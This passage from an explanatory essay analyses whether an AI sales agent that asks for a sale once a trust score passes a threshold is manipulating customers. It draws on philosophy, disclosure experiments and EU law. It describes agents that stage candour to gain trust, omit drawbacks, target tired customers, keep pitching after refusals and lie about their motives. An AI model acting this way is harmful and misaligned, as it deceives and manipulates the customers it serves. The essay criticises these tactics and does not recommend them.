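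## When the timing becomes manipulation

This experiment would show a shop whether waiting for trust sells more mattresses, but not whether the agent treated customers fairly. Few people would defend selling an extra-firm mattress at 11:40 p.m. to a tired customer with a bad shoulder. Version C of the rule is harder to judge, because everything the agent says is true but it chooses what to say in order to raise trust and make a sale.

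Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish it from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealership's manager who wants the sales team to work late. The manager can persuade them by pointing out that shoppers stay out later in summer or by offering overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening to fire anyone who refuses. Either way, the staff understand what is happening and decide how to respond. If the manager makes that threat without the power to fire anyone, it is manipulation, because the staff are responding to a danger that doesn't exist.

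Lies like this one are easy to judge. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative when nobody lies, and whether version C is manipulative depends on which of them is right.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. The person either isn't aware of the influence or can't easily become aware of it, because it defeats assumptions that are usually reliable. Manipulation typically also exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it is more worrying the more closely it targets an individual, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

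A true statement can therefore be manipulative. Suppose you plan to spend the evening drinking, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though you approve of the result, because your friends secretly planned to influence your decision. An agent that mentions the £30 collection fee to win trust does something similar.

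Sellers can also hide the reason for their timing. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied offering such targeting. Susser and colleagues consider the practice described in the document clearly manipulative, partly because few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment.

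This account needs some limit on how much people must know, since nobody knows everything that affects their choices. For this reason, Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, doubts that hiddenness can define manipulation. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't have to explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues reply that people can guess roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures so that smokers would switch to drinking, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

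Mattress customers can similarly guess that the agent wants to sell them something and will ask when they seem ready, but they probably wouldn't guess that it mentioned the collection fee to raise their trust score from 0.66 to 0.74.

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation harms people even when they would have made the same choice anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. A customer who would have bought the hybrid regardless can still object to an agent that secretly steered them towards it.

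### Reflection and good reasons

Sunstein defines influence as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to think a choice over. His definition concerns how people decide, not what they know. Advertisers often appeal to quick, automatic thinking and avoid the slower thinking that weighs costs and benefits.

On this definition, manipulation comes in degrees. Suppose officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple if they don't change a habit, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is accurate, but Sunstein counts it as at least mildly manipulative because it alarms people more than the plain numbers would. An agent could do the same by telling the mattress customer that complaints about a rival model have tripled, without mentioning that they rose from one to three.

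Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition already contains a judgement about how much reflection people are owed. Rapport is a further problem because people rarely reflect before warming to someone, and perhaps shouldn't have to. Barnhill (2016) questioned the definition partly because some responses are properly unreflective. Sunstein concedes that trying to change such responses by non-rational means might also be manipulative, which his definition doesn't cover. Praising a customer's taste could be an example.

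The philosopher Robert Noggle offered a different standard in 1996, which Susser and colleagues summarise. Ideally, our beliefs are true, we want what we have reason to want, and our emotions suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to push their beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals. An agent would manipulate a customer by making them believe that an extra-firm mattress suits a sore shoulder, want a bed they can't afford, or panic about a sale that ends at midnight.

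On Noggle's account, the verdict on version C depends mainly on whether the agent is as trustworthy as it seems. A customer who hears about the collection fee may conclude that the agent volunteers bad news. That conclusion is false if the agent doesn't mention that the guarantee excludes shallow dips. But if the agent tells customers every important drawback, they are right to trust it more, and Noggle would have little to object to.

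Noggle and Barnhill disagree about how to set the ideals. Noggle uses what the manipulator thinks the other person ought to believe, want or feel, while Barnhill uses what is really in that person's interest. This matters when an agent makes an honest mistake. If the shop sincerely believes that its foam suits heavy couples, selling it to them isn't manipulation by Noggle's standard, even if they sleep badly on it.

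### Indifference to the customer's reasons

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and gives examples in which the manipulator acts openly. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, an employee drinks in front of a colleague who is recovering from alcoholism, hoping the colleague will relapse and lose out on a promotion.

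Susser and colleagues don't count either case as manipulation. They think that people who know they are facing guilt or temptation can weigh it like any other influence. In their view, people who can't resist it are coerced, and those who could resist but give in are acting on bad reasons. This division seems too simple for the recovering alcoholic, whose colleague exploits a weakness but still leaves them some choice.

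Klenk also points out that if manipulation is defined by being hidden, whether it happened can depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose two customers hear the same remark about the collection fee. One thinks "most places hide that", and the other thinks "you're only saying that to win me over". Only the first has missed the influence, though the agent treated both the same way. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, even if they don't always work.

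Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a way of getting someone to do something without caring whether it shows them any reasons they have to do it. A meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to increase use whether or not they gave people such reasons, but not if the designers chose them because they show people why they might want to meditate.

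Klenk's account gives the clearest verdict on version C, which is that it manipulates the customer. The agent chose the remark about the collection fee for its effect on trust, even though the remark is useful to the customer, and would have chosen one about the weather if that had raised the trust estimate more. Checking that the mattress fits doesn't change the verdict, because it only helps establish that the customer has reasons to buy, and Klenk is concerned with whether the agent's method reveals those reasons.

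Klenk's account also covers timing that nobody planned. If a shop trains its agent only to make sales, the agent may learn to ask for them late at night without anyone having decided that it should. Susser and colleagues and Sunstein both require a manipulator who acts intentionally, so they would have trouble identifying one until someone at the shop noticed the pattern and kept it. For Klenk, it may be enough that the shop wanted sales and didn't care how the agent got them.

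Klenk admits that this makes many ordinary sales manipulative, since sellers often don't aim to reveal the buyer's reasons, and proposes that we stop treating "manipulation" as a condemnation. Parents influence small children this way all the time, often for good reasons. Sunstein's reply to critics, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), similarly separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it is justified. Calling version C manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether a shop may use it.

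### Trust that survives the truth

These accounts judge a single act of influence, but a trust-threshold rule also creates a relationship, however short. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier proposes a test for whether such a relationship is decent. Under her test, trust is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew about that reliance.

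Baier's main example is a marriage in which a husband trusts his wife to bring up their children. If he relies on her love for the children, her love probably won't weaken when she finds out. But if he relies on her fear of losing her income, she will tend to look for ways around him once she knows. If she hides things from him and relies on his gullibility, he will become less gullible when he finds out. This kind of exposure usually ends a person's ignorance but not their pride in doing a job well.

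For the mattress agent, the test is to imagine telling the customer what the shop relies on to keep their trust. Saying "We rely on your noticing that our answers are correct" would do no damage. Saying "We rely on your thinking we're honest when we admit a small fault" would make the next admission less convincing. Saying "We rely on your being too tired to ask about firmness" would end the conversation. Actually telling customers might not solve the problem, since many might ignore the notice.

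Baier also says that people can betray trust by doing more than they were entrusted to do. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if they meant well. The mattress customer has asked the agent to help find a bed, which doesn't include managing the customer's opinion of the agent. In *The possibility of sustaining trust*, Baier (1994) calls it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave wrong. A shop that sets out to raise trust is therefore more to blame if its advice turns out to be bad.

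Baier acknowledges weaknesses in the test. It barely applies to brief encounters, so it fits an agent that talks to the same customer for several weeks better than one that sells a mattress in ten minutes. It also assumes that people resent others relying on their fear or ignorance, so a bad arrangement can pass the test if the customer doesn't mind.

### Verdicts on the four versions

The table applies these philosophers' ideas to trust thresholds, which none of them wrote about. The middle four columns show whether each version counts as manipulation.

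| Version | Susser and colleagues | Sunstein | Noggle | Klenk | Baier's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: waits until the product fits and it has answered the questions | No | No | No | No | Passes |
| B: waits for trust without raising it | Probably not | Not usually | No | Yes, in its timing | Probably passes |
| C: raises trust by truthful means | Yes, if it hides its purpose | Mildly | If it seems more trustworthy than it is | Yes | Fails if the trust depends on staged candour |
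| D: raises trust, conceals the rule and asks when checking is least likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |

Version A passes every test because the agent makes its sales request after the customer has the information they need. It passes even Klenk's demanding test, since the agent chooses its answers and timing to make the customer's reasons clear.

Version B gives the same answers as an agent with no trust estimate, so it doesn't distort what the customer believes. Its timing is partly hidden, but customers expect a seller to wait until the customer seems ready. On Klenk's account, though, the timing is manipulative, because the agent asks at 0.70 when the customer is more likely to say yes, whether or not they have learned anything relevant to the purchase. If a friend's recommendation starts the estimate at 0.80, the agent asks before the customer has any reason to choose one mattress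 over another, and Sunstein might object to that case too.

The accounts disagree most about version C because each applies a different test. Susser and colleagues would ask whether the customer can tell why the agent mentioned the fee, Noggle would ask whether the customer ends up with a false belief, and Klenk would ask how the agent chose the remark. An agent could pass any one of these tests and still fail another. For example, announcing that it tries to win customers' trust would pass Susser and colleagues' test but not Klenk's.

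Klenk seems to identify the real problem with version C, which is how the agent selects true statements. In a single conversation, an agent that picks remarks to raise trust may say exactly the same things as one that picks them to inform, but over a thousand conversations it will leave out the guarantee's exclusion far more often, because mentioning it lowers the trust estimate. Sunstein, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, lists hiding crucial information as one way to prevent people from making an informed choice. A shop could remove most of the harm by making its version C agent disclose every important drawback, though Klenk would still call the agent careless.

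In its full form, version D fails every test. The accounts disagree about a milder variant, in which the agent says only true things about a mattress that suits the customer but hides the rule, much as they do about version C. Baier remarks that criminals have understood the different forms of trust better than moral philosophers have, and research on fraud, such as *PhySE* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar rule of gaining trust first and then exploiting it.

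### When waiting helps the customer

Waiting to ask for a sale can respect a customer's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices for their own reasons. It gives someone shopping for a mattress time to find out that cheap foam sags, measure the bedroom and look at a second shop. They can also leave without having to refuse. The matchmaking agent that kept pitching after parents had said no three times would have treated them better by waiting.

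Waiting for trust before making a sales request can also undermine customers' autonomy. Customers who trust the agent tend to check less, so the rule may delay the request until they are least likely to notice a mistake.

Whether it is a good time to ask depends on why the trust estimate rises. In the worked example of Bayes' rule, a challenge to one of the agent's claims halves the odds that the customer trusts it. A customer at 0.74 who questions the springs would drop to 0.59, and the agent would hold back its request. In effect, the agent waits until the customer stops challenging its claims. The estimate may be 0.74 whether they stop because the agent gave a good answer, which makes it a considerate time to ask, or because it is late and they are tired, which makes it a bad time.

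A hypothetical example shows what a shop gains by asking customers when they are tired. Suppose the extra-firm mattress is wrong for everyone in a group. Customers notice this 70% of the time when alert and 20% of the time when tired, and everyone who doesn't notice buys. With the shop's earlier payoffs of 100 for a sale and −20 for a refusal, a request is worth an average of 16 if the customer is alert and 76 if they are tired. The extra 60 comes entirely from people who would have refused if they had been more alert.

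If the mattress suits everyone, there is no mismatch to notice, so the shop gains little by waiting until customers are tired. It may still gain some sales, because alert people sometimes talk themselves out of a good purchase. But if a shop finds that asking tired customers is much more profitable, it should suspect that it is selling people things they don't need.

An estimate of the customer's understanding would lead to better timing. It would rise when the customer could say what the mattress costs to return and why it suits a side sleeper, and stay low if they had only become friendly. But it would no longer measure trust, and using it would make version B close to version A.

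Uber's messages to its drivers show how a true statement can be badly timed. Susser and colleagues describe a notification telling drivers who try to log off that they are, for example, $10 away from making $330. The figure may be correct, but $330 is an arbitrary target, and the message exploits people's preoccupation with goals just as they have decided to stop. A mattress agent that waits for the customer to say goodnight before mentioning a discount exploits the same weakness in the customer's resolve.

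### The case for the seller

The most common defence is that human sellers do all of this already. Cassell and Bickmore note that the Fuller Brush Company's door-to-door salesmen relied on eye contact and a winning smile to keep the door open. Telemarketers later learned to use people's names and ask how they were. A good mattress salesperson watches for signs of trust and may have a rehearsed story about a small fault in the product.

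This shows that version C isn't new, but not that it is harmless. If rehearsed candour is manipulative in software, it is also manipulative in a showroom. Software can also use it on a far larger scale. Susser and colleagues point out that television advertising mostly exploits weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, while an online system can look for the weaknesses of one particular customer.

Human sellers also have limits that a program may lack. A salesperson can feel sorry for a tired customer and tell them to sleep on it, even if that means losing a commission. Baier observes that we rely on a shopkeeper's interest in profits but may also trust them to want customers to come to no harm, at least when this costs the shop nothing. An agent that maximises sales has no such wish unless the shop builds in an equivalent.

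Gulati and Oliver add that a chatbot, unlike a human seller, has no moral accountability. They also argue that people share more in a text chat because nobody seems to be watching or judging them. The customer may therefore mention the divorce because the agent isn't a person, and the agent may count that as a sign of trust.

Another defence is that customers expect a seller to sell, and Sunstein largely accepts it. Everyone knows that a car company wants to sell cars, so an advertisement with attractive people and no useful facts is acceptable by ordinary conventions. A job applicant may likewise try to be likeable. But Sunstein thinks it goes too far to conclude that people have consented to every form of manipulation. The objection to manipulation is stronger when it serves the manipulator's own interests and bypasses the other person's deliberation.

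Customers may also expect a sales pitch without expecting the agent to keep estimating how much they trust it. They can discount praise for a mattress because they know who profits from it. A remark that seems to go against the seller's interest, such as a warning about a fee, is harder to discount if they don't know the agent chose it to win them over. The chat may also look more like advice than advertising. Susser and colleagues criticise advertisements that imitate news articles for a similar reason, since people judge what they read by the kind of text they think it is.

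Knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it from working. Klenk describes a marketing expert who has no plans for children and sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are appearing, but she still starts to doubt her decision.

A better defence of version C is that the customer's trust may be based on good information. Agents often raise trust by answering questions correctly, which informs the customer and gives them good reason to rely on the agent. A shop therefore shouldn't avoid every remark that raises trust. But the defence only works if the agent is equally willing to say true things that lower trust, and version C gives it no reason to say them.

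Sunstein also considers whether a little manipulation could leave people better off. A customer with a sore shoulder might put off buying a mattress that would help for months. Judged by welfare alone, manipulation would not be wrong if the manipulator knew everything relevant and cared only about the customer. Shops rarely meet either condition, because they profit from the sale and know less than the customer does about the shoulder, the bedroom and what else the £560 could buy. Sunstein asks why someone who really wanted to help wouldn't simply try to persuade the customer.

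Finally, a shop can manipulate customers even if they are free to refuse, close the window or return the mattress within 60 nights. That freedom rules out coercion, but manipulation is a separate wrong. It can be harder to resist because people may not notice it, whereas Susser and colleagues point out that people almost always know when someone is coercing them. The right to return a mattress limits the damage only for customers who realise they made a mistake, and someone who sleeps badly on the extra-firm model may blame their shoulder instead.

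## What disclosure changes

If version C is manipulative because customers can't see why the agent chooses its remarks, a shop might try to fix this by telling them why. But the shop could disclose any of four separate facts, and a customer who knows one may not know the others.

| Notice | What the mattress agent might write | What the customer could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine notice | "I'm an AI assistant." | Ask for a human |
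| Merchant notice | "The shop runs me to sell its mattresses." | Discount the praise and try another shop |
| Score notice | "I estimate how much you trust me from what you write." | Keep personal details back |
| Timing notice | "I'll suggest ordering when that estimate reaches 70%." | Look at the product again before saying yes |

Most of the research is on the machine notice. *Feeling or thinking?*, a paper on AI customer service in online education, reviews work on whether, when and in how much detail to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A few experiments on profit motives are relevant to the merchant notice. Nobody seems to have tested a score notice or a timing notice, so their effects can only be inferred.

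### How people discount a sales message

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) sets out the standard theory of how people cope with sales talk. As Tannenbaum summarises it in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, the model separates the claims in a message from what people believe about the attempt to influence them. Once people see a remark as part of a sale, they tend to discount it. For example, they would take "Your old mattress is probably causing the sore shoulder" as a diagnosis from a physiotherapist but as a pitch from a mattress shop.

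Bayes' rule shows why a merchant notice may not be enough. Suppose a customer thinks the agent is equally likely to be candid or to want only a sale, and expects a candid agent to mention the £30 collection fee unprompted 60% of the time and a sales-driven one 10%. If the agent mentions the fee unprompted, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the customer's probability that the agent is candid rises from 0.50 to 0.86.

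Telling this customer that the agent works for the shop changes nothing, because they already knew that the shop wanted a sale, which is why the agent's admission about the fee impressed them. But if the agent gives a score notice and adds that it picks remarks that raise the score, the customer realises that a sales-driven agent would mention the fee just as often as a candid one. The ratio is then 1, and their belief stays at 0.50.

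### The 2019 experiment on sales calls

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, ran the best-known test of telling customers that a caller is a machine. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly scripted sales call about renewing a loan from a proficient worker, an inexperienced worker or a voice chatbot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the chatbot revealed that it was a machine at the start of the conversation, after it, after the customer had bought something, or not at all.

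When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it was as effective at selling as the proficient workers and four times as effective as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. If an undisclosed chatbot sold to 10 of every 100 customers, a disclosed one would sell to about 2, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that inexperienced workers would sell to.

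Calls also became much shorter. According to *Frontiers*, customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as before. Luo and colleagues checked that hang-ups did not explain the result.

This drop is weak evidence for the persuasion knowledge model. Everyone who answered knew it was a sales call, and the sales motive was the same whether the caller was a human or a chatbot. The notice only told customers that the seller was a chatbot, which they disliked.

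Later disclosure reduced sales less than earlier disclosure did. A notice after the purchase can hardly reduce purchases, so its lack of effect means little. A notice after the conversation but before the decision may have reduced sales less because customers had already heard the chatbot do its job well, or because they had already made up their minds and did not want to reconsider. If the second explanation is right, late disclosure protects sales because it comes too late to help customers decide.

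Customers with previous experience of AI also reacted less strongly, which suggested that the penalty might shrink. But Luo was not optimistic at the time, saying in Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020) that disclosed chatbots "are not going anywhere currently".

### Now that customers are used to AI

Later experiments mostly find a smaller penalty. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a truck-sharing platform had a voice chatbot call 11,000 drivers, and announcing at the start that it was a chatbot cut the chance of a response by about 11%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 79.7%, because responding to a call about work is a much smaller commitment than renewing a loan.

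The platform also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words, which raised the response rate by over 5.6% and the share of drivers who intended to accept an order by over 10.1%. Results still improved when the chatbot used them and disclosed that it wasn't human. Drivers were also more willing to give information to a chatbot that spoke this way. A sales agent that counts shared information as a sign of trust would therefore raise its own estimate of trust by using interjections and filler words.

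*When Sales Agents Aren't Human*, by De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, summarises three experiments, published in 2025, in which people ordered pizza from a working chatbot. Disclosing that the agent was a machine lowered trust in the firm and intention to buy, even though the chatbot made no mistakes. Emojis, humour and personalised language eliminated these drops. In the third experiment, a notice before the chat had no negative effect, but saying "I'm a chatbot" in the middle of it lowered trust among people with a strong prejudice against machines.

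That is nearly the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found about timing. One possible reason is that the pizza customers had come to order something, whereas the loan customers had answered an unexpected call. Some people may also have overlooked the notice before the chat, in which case it could not have reduced their trust. The pizza experiments appeared in 2025, but the journal received the first version of the paper in January 2022, so at least some of the data probably predates ChatGPT.

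*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. The average aversion to AI is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a person dealing with an AI would react less favourably than one dealing with the alternative about 56% of the time (50% would mean no difference). According to the analysis, the aversion is also changing quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pools 943 results and likewise finds that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

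The most recent evidence from real purchases is the field trial of the sales agent Javo, whose greeting included the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 websites with staffed live chat, Tannenbaum found that 11.26% of visitors who engaged with Javo bought something or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with the shops' human staff. This doesn't isolate the effect of the notice, because no visitors met an unlabelled Javo and the comparison excludes anyone who saw the word "AI" and never replied. Across all visitors, including those who ignored the chat, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent. The company that sells Javo ran the trial, but the results are hard to reconcile with a penalty near 80% for customers who come to a website of their own accord.

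### When the profit motive is visible

Telling people that they are talking to an AI can even help the seller. *Something Smells Fishy* (Hwang, Lee and Yoon, 2025) found in five experiments that people believed an AI sales assistant more than a human one when the attempt to sell was obvious. Participants assumed that an AI was less likely to have a hidden motive. The AI's advantage shrank when people also saw information about the company, which reminded them who was behind the assistant.

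A mattress agent that discloses only that it is an AI may leave customers worse informed. They learn that it earns no commission and conclude that nobody is trying to profit from its advice. The merchant notice corrects this mistake, but a shop has an obvious reason to make the notice less prominent.

Tannenbaum cites experiments from two other papers as evidence that visible profit motives change how customers react to AI sellers. Farmer and Harding (2026) reported in *Artificial persuasion* that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, relative to one recommended by a human. Liu, Wang and Zhu (2025) applied the persuasion knowledge model to AI-assisted selling in *You plan to manipulate me*. Tannenbaum also cites work by Yang, Gu and Chen (2023) on the commercial penalty for an agent that seems to pursue only profit.

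These results fit together if people trust the machine at first because they assume it has no motive to sell. A human salesperson has little of that trust to lose, because customers already expect them to want the sale. Customers might also think that a salesperson on commission still cares about them a little, but doubt that a program does.

Customers may give AI agents the most credit when they are least able to check what the agents say. *Human Versus AI in Checkout Charity* (2025) concludes that AI agents asking for donations can increase trust among shoppers who are sceptical or mentally stretched, and advises retailers to use them in high-pressure settings. Donating at a till is different from buying a mattress late at night, but telling tired customers that they are talking to a machine may do little on its own to protect them.

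### Whether people take notices in

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the best evidence on whether customers understand a warning. In it, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book by only 5.7 percentage points.

That reduction is uncertain, partly because the people who saw the warning took part in a separate study about two weeks after those who didn't. Even accounting only for sampling error, the effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 1. The warning may have helped somewhat, but it clearly left most of the persuasion in place.

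After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by almost the same amount among people who had seen the warning as in the other groups that had faced persuasion. If the warning and labels had already made the persuasion plain, the explanation should have surprised them less. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but did not connect this with how the chatbot talked about them.

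The chatbot also used much the same techniques with the label as without it, and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. A mattress agent could likewise use a score notice to its advantage by saying, "I keep track of how much you trust me because your trust matters to us."

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 14.8 percentage points lower when models had instructions to conceal their intent to persuade than when a warning disclosed it, probably because the concealing models had to hold back their strongest techniques. A shop that worries about losing sales through disclosure may lose more by hiding the persuasion.

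### The dilemma

If the mattress shop adds all four notices and sales fall, some of its sales must have depended on customers not knowing how the agent worked. If sales don't fall, it is hard to see whom the notices protected. Disclosure then seems either to prove that the shop was doing something wrong or to achieve nothing.

Neither conclusion follows from sales alone. The loan customers who refused a disclosed chatbot were turning down the same loan from an equally competent seller, so not knowing it was a chatbot had not necessarily hurt them. They may still have had good reason to want to know, since people can prefer not to discuss their debts with a machine. But a customer who backs out after learning why the agent mentioned the collection fee has corrected a mistaken belief about the agent's candour, and the sale depended on that belief.

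Steady sales are also ambiguous. Customers may have understood the notice and still wanted the mattress, they may never have read it, or they may have read it and been swayed anyway, like Klenk's marketing expert with the baby advertisements. In the last two cases, Baier's test of whether trust would survive knowledge of what the other side relies on gives a misleading pass.

Asking which customers change their minds is more useful. In an invented example, the agent offers the extra-firm mattress to 1,000 people, and the mattress suits half of them.

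| | Buyers it suits | Buyers it doesn't suit | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| A notice that puts people off the agent | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| A notice that makes people check the mattress | 190 | 110 | 300 |
| A notice that also prompts better questions | 250 | 150 | 400 |

Two of these notices cut sales by a quarter, but one prevents 90 bad purchases and 10 good ones, while the other prevents 50 of each. The last notice stops 50 people from buying a mattress that doesn't suit them but leaves total sales unchanged, so a shop that looked only at its revenue would think the notice had no effect.

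Disclosure matters less under version A because the agent doesn't ask the 500 people the mattress doesn't suit to buy it. A shop that relies on a notice to stop bad sales leaves customers to do screening that the agent could have done.

### Whether disclosure can raise trust

A score notice is an admission, and admissions can win people's trust. If the trust estimate is 0.66 and the customer answers the notice with "Thanks for being upfront", the agent may raise the estimate to 0.74 and ask for the sale. A version C agent could learn to save the notice for when it would push the estimate past the threshold. The notice would be true, but the agent would be using it to manage the customer's trust, as it used the collection fee.

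Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less. Changing the wording of the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't prevent this. Trust fell less among those who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell.

However, *The transparency dilemma* also reports that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. A shop that keeps its trust estimate secret therefore risks a larger loss of trust if an employee, journalist or customer reveals it. People might well react more strongly to a hidden trust score than to a colleague's use of AI, since the score is about them.

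### At the start or at the request

A customer who learns from a notice at the start that the agent is scoring their trust can decide not to mention the divorce. They can also challenge a claim to lower the score and put off the request. Cassell and Bickmore wanted users of REA to have this kind of control. After adding the notice, the shop would have to measure its likelihood ratios again, since customers who know about the score will write different messages.

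An early notice is weak because people forget it or never connect it with the later sales request. "I'll suggest ordering when my estimate of your trust reaches 70%" means little to somebody who has just arrived to ask about a sore shoulder. By the time the agent offers to order the hybrid mattress, the customer has had a friendly conversation about foam and is thinking about delivery on Thursday.

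A disclosure notice shown with the sales request comes when it is relevant, but under a trust-threshold rule that is also when the customer trusts the agent most and is least inclined to check. The notice can't protect details the customer has already given away. Experience with the pizza chatbot suggests that an interruption may also annoy people who dislike machines, without making anyone think harder about the product.

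The four facts can be disclosed at different times. The machine, merchant and score notices belong at the start because they affect whom the customer talks to and what they say. The timing notice is most useful just before the request, especially if it includes something the customer can check: "I'm about to suggest ordering because you seem to trust my advice. Before you decide, the guarantee doesn't cover shallow dips."

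The agent could then wait for a reply before making its sales request. If the customer answers "So you were just buttering me up?", the trust estimate falls below the 0.70 threshold and the agent doesn't make the request. If the customer ignores the notice and asks about delivery, the estimate stays above the threshold and the agent makes the request, even though the customer has learned nothing from the notice.

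## How European Union law treats it

No European Union law in force specifies when a sales agent may ask for an order, and none mentions trust scores. Broader rules cover lies, omissions and the use of personal data in connection with the request, and two proposals from autumn 2026 would add to them. These rules would bind the mattress shop even if it operated from Britain, as long as it sold to customers in an EU country such as Ireland. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal that also describes the current law, the rules on unfair selling apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU.

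### Unfair selling: the law in force

The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which every member state has written into its national law. It bans a list of practices outright. It bans other practices that are misleading, aggressive or short of professional diligence only if they are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Susser and colleagues think manipulation wrongs even a customer who would have bought the hybrid anyway. Under the directive, that customer has a complaint only if the same tactic would probably change the average consumer's decision.

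EU law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the EU's Court of Justice held that cognitive biases and other constraints can impair this consumer's decisions too. The case concerned an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside personal loans. The court held that a national authority may require the seller to give customers time to reflect between the two contracts, but only after finding the practice unfair, and only if no milder measure would work as well.

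A statement can mislead under the directive even if it is factually correct, and a seller must not deceive people about matters including its motives and the nature of the sales process. The version D agent makes a false statement about its motives when it tells the customer that it is only trying to help. It also misleads the customer about fitness for purpose by implying that an extra-firm mattress suits a side sleeper with a sore shoulder. The shop may also have to put this right under the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods, which requires a product to suit any particular purpose that the customer mentioned and the seller accepted.

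Saying nothing about the trust score is harder to challenge. The directive bans omitting material information, meaning what the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The score arguably qualifies, because a customer who knew about it would give less weight to the agent's remark about the collection fee. But the directive's list of what a seller must include in an offer covers things like the product's main characteristics, price and delivery arrangements, but not sales technique. A seller must also disclose its commercial intent unless this is obvious from the context, as it usually is on a mattress shop's own website.

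Omitting the guarantee's exclusion of shallow dips is more likely to be unlawful. A couple who asked whether foam sags would want to know about the exclusion before paying £560, and a version C agent might leave it out to protect its trust estimate.

The Consumer Rights Directive gives most people who buy online 14 days to withdraw. The Court of Justice held in 2019, in a case against the German online shop slewo, that this right covers mattresses even after the buyer has removed the protective film. If a shop wants the buyer to pay for returning something too bulky for ordinary post, it must state the cost before the sale. So if the £30 collection fee applies during those 14 days, the admission that won the customer over was information the shop had to give anyway.

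### Pressure and vulnerability

Version D's timing could also make it an aggressive practice. A practice can be aggressive if it uses undue influence, which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider the practice's timing and persistence, among other things. The matchmaking agent's persistence would count against it, because it kept pitching after three refusals.

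The definition still requires pressure, though, and a trust-threshold agent may apply very little. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a phone company's customers had to decide whether to sign a contract while the courier who had brought it waited. The Court of Justice held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier made customers uneasy, for instance by warning that delaying would mean worse terms. A friendly message late at night arguably applies less pressure than a waiting courier.

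The Commission takes a broader view in its 2021 guidance on the directive, though the guidance doesn't bind courts. In one of its examples, a trader works out that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements to match. The Commission thinks exploiting vulnerabilities like this could amount to undue influence. An agent does much the same if it learns when a particular customer tires and stops asking questions, and makes its sales request then. Versions B and C don't look for weak moments, so this argument applies to them only if their trust estimates happen to rise when customers are tired or upset.

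The directive also protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of their age, their credulity, or a mental or physical infirmity, provided the trader could reasonably foresee the problem. Courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. Loneliness and divorce aren't on the list, but the rules on aggressive practices also take into account whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A recent divorce might qualify. The shop could claim that it was unaware of the divorce because only its software had processed that information, but this defence seems weak when the company built the software to act on what customers reveal.

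### The AI Act: harm first

The AI Act's bans on manipulation have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

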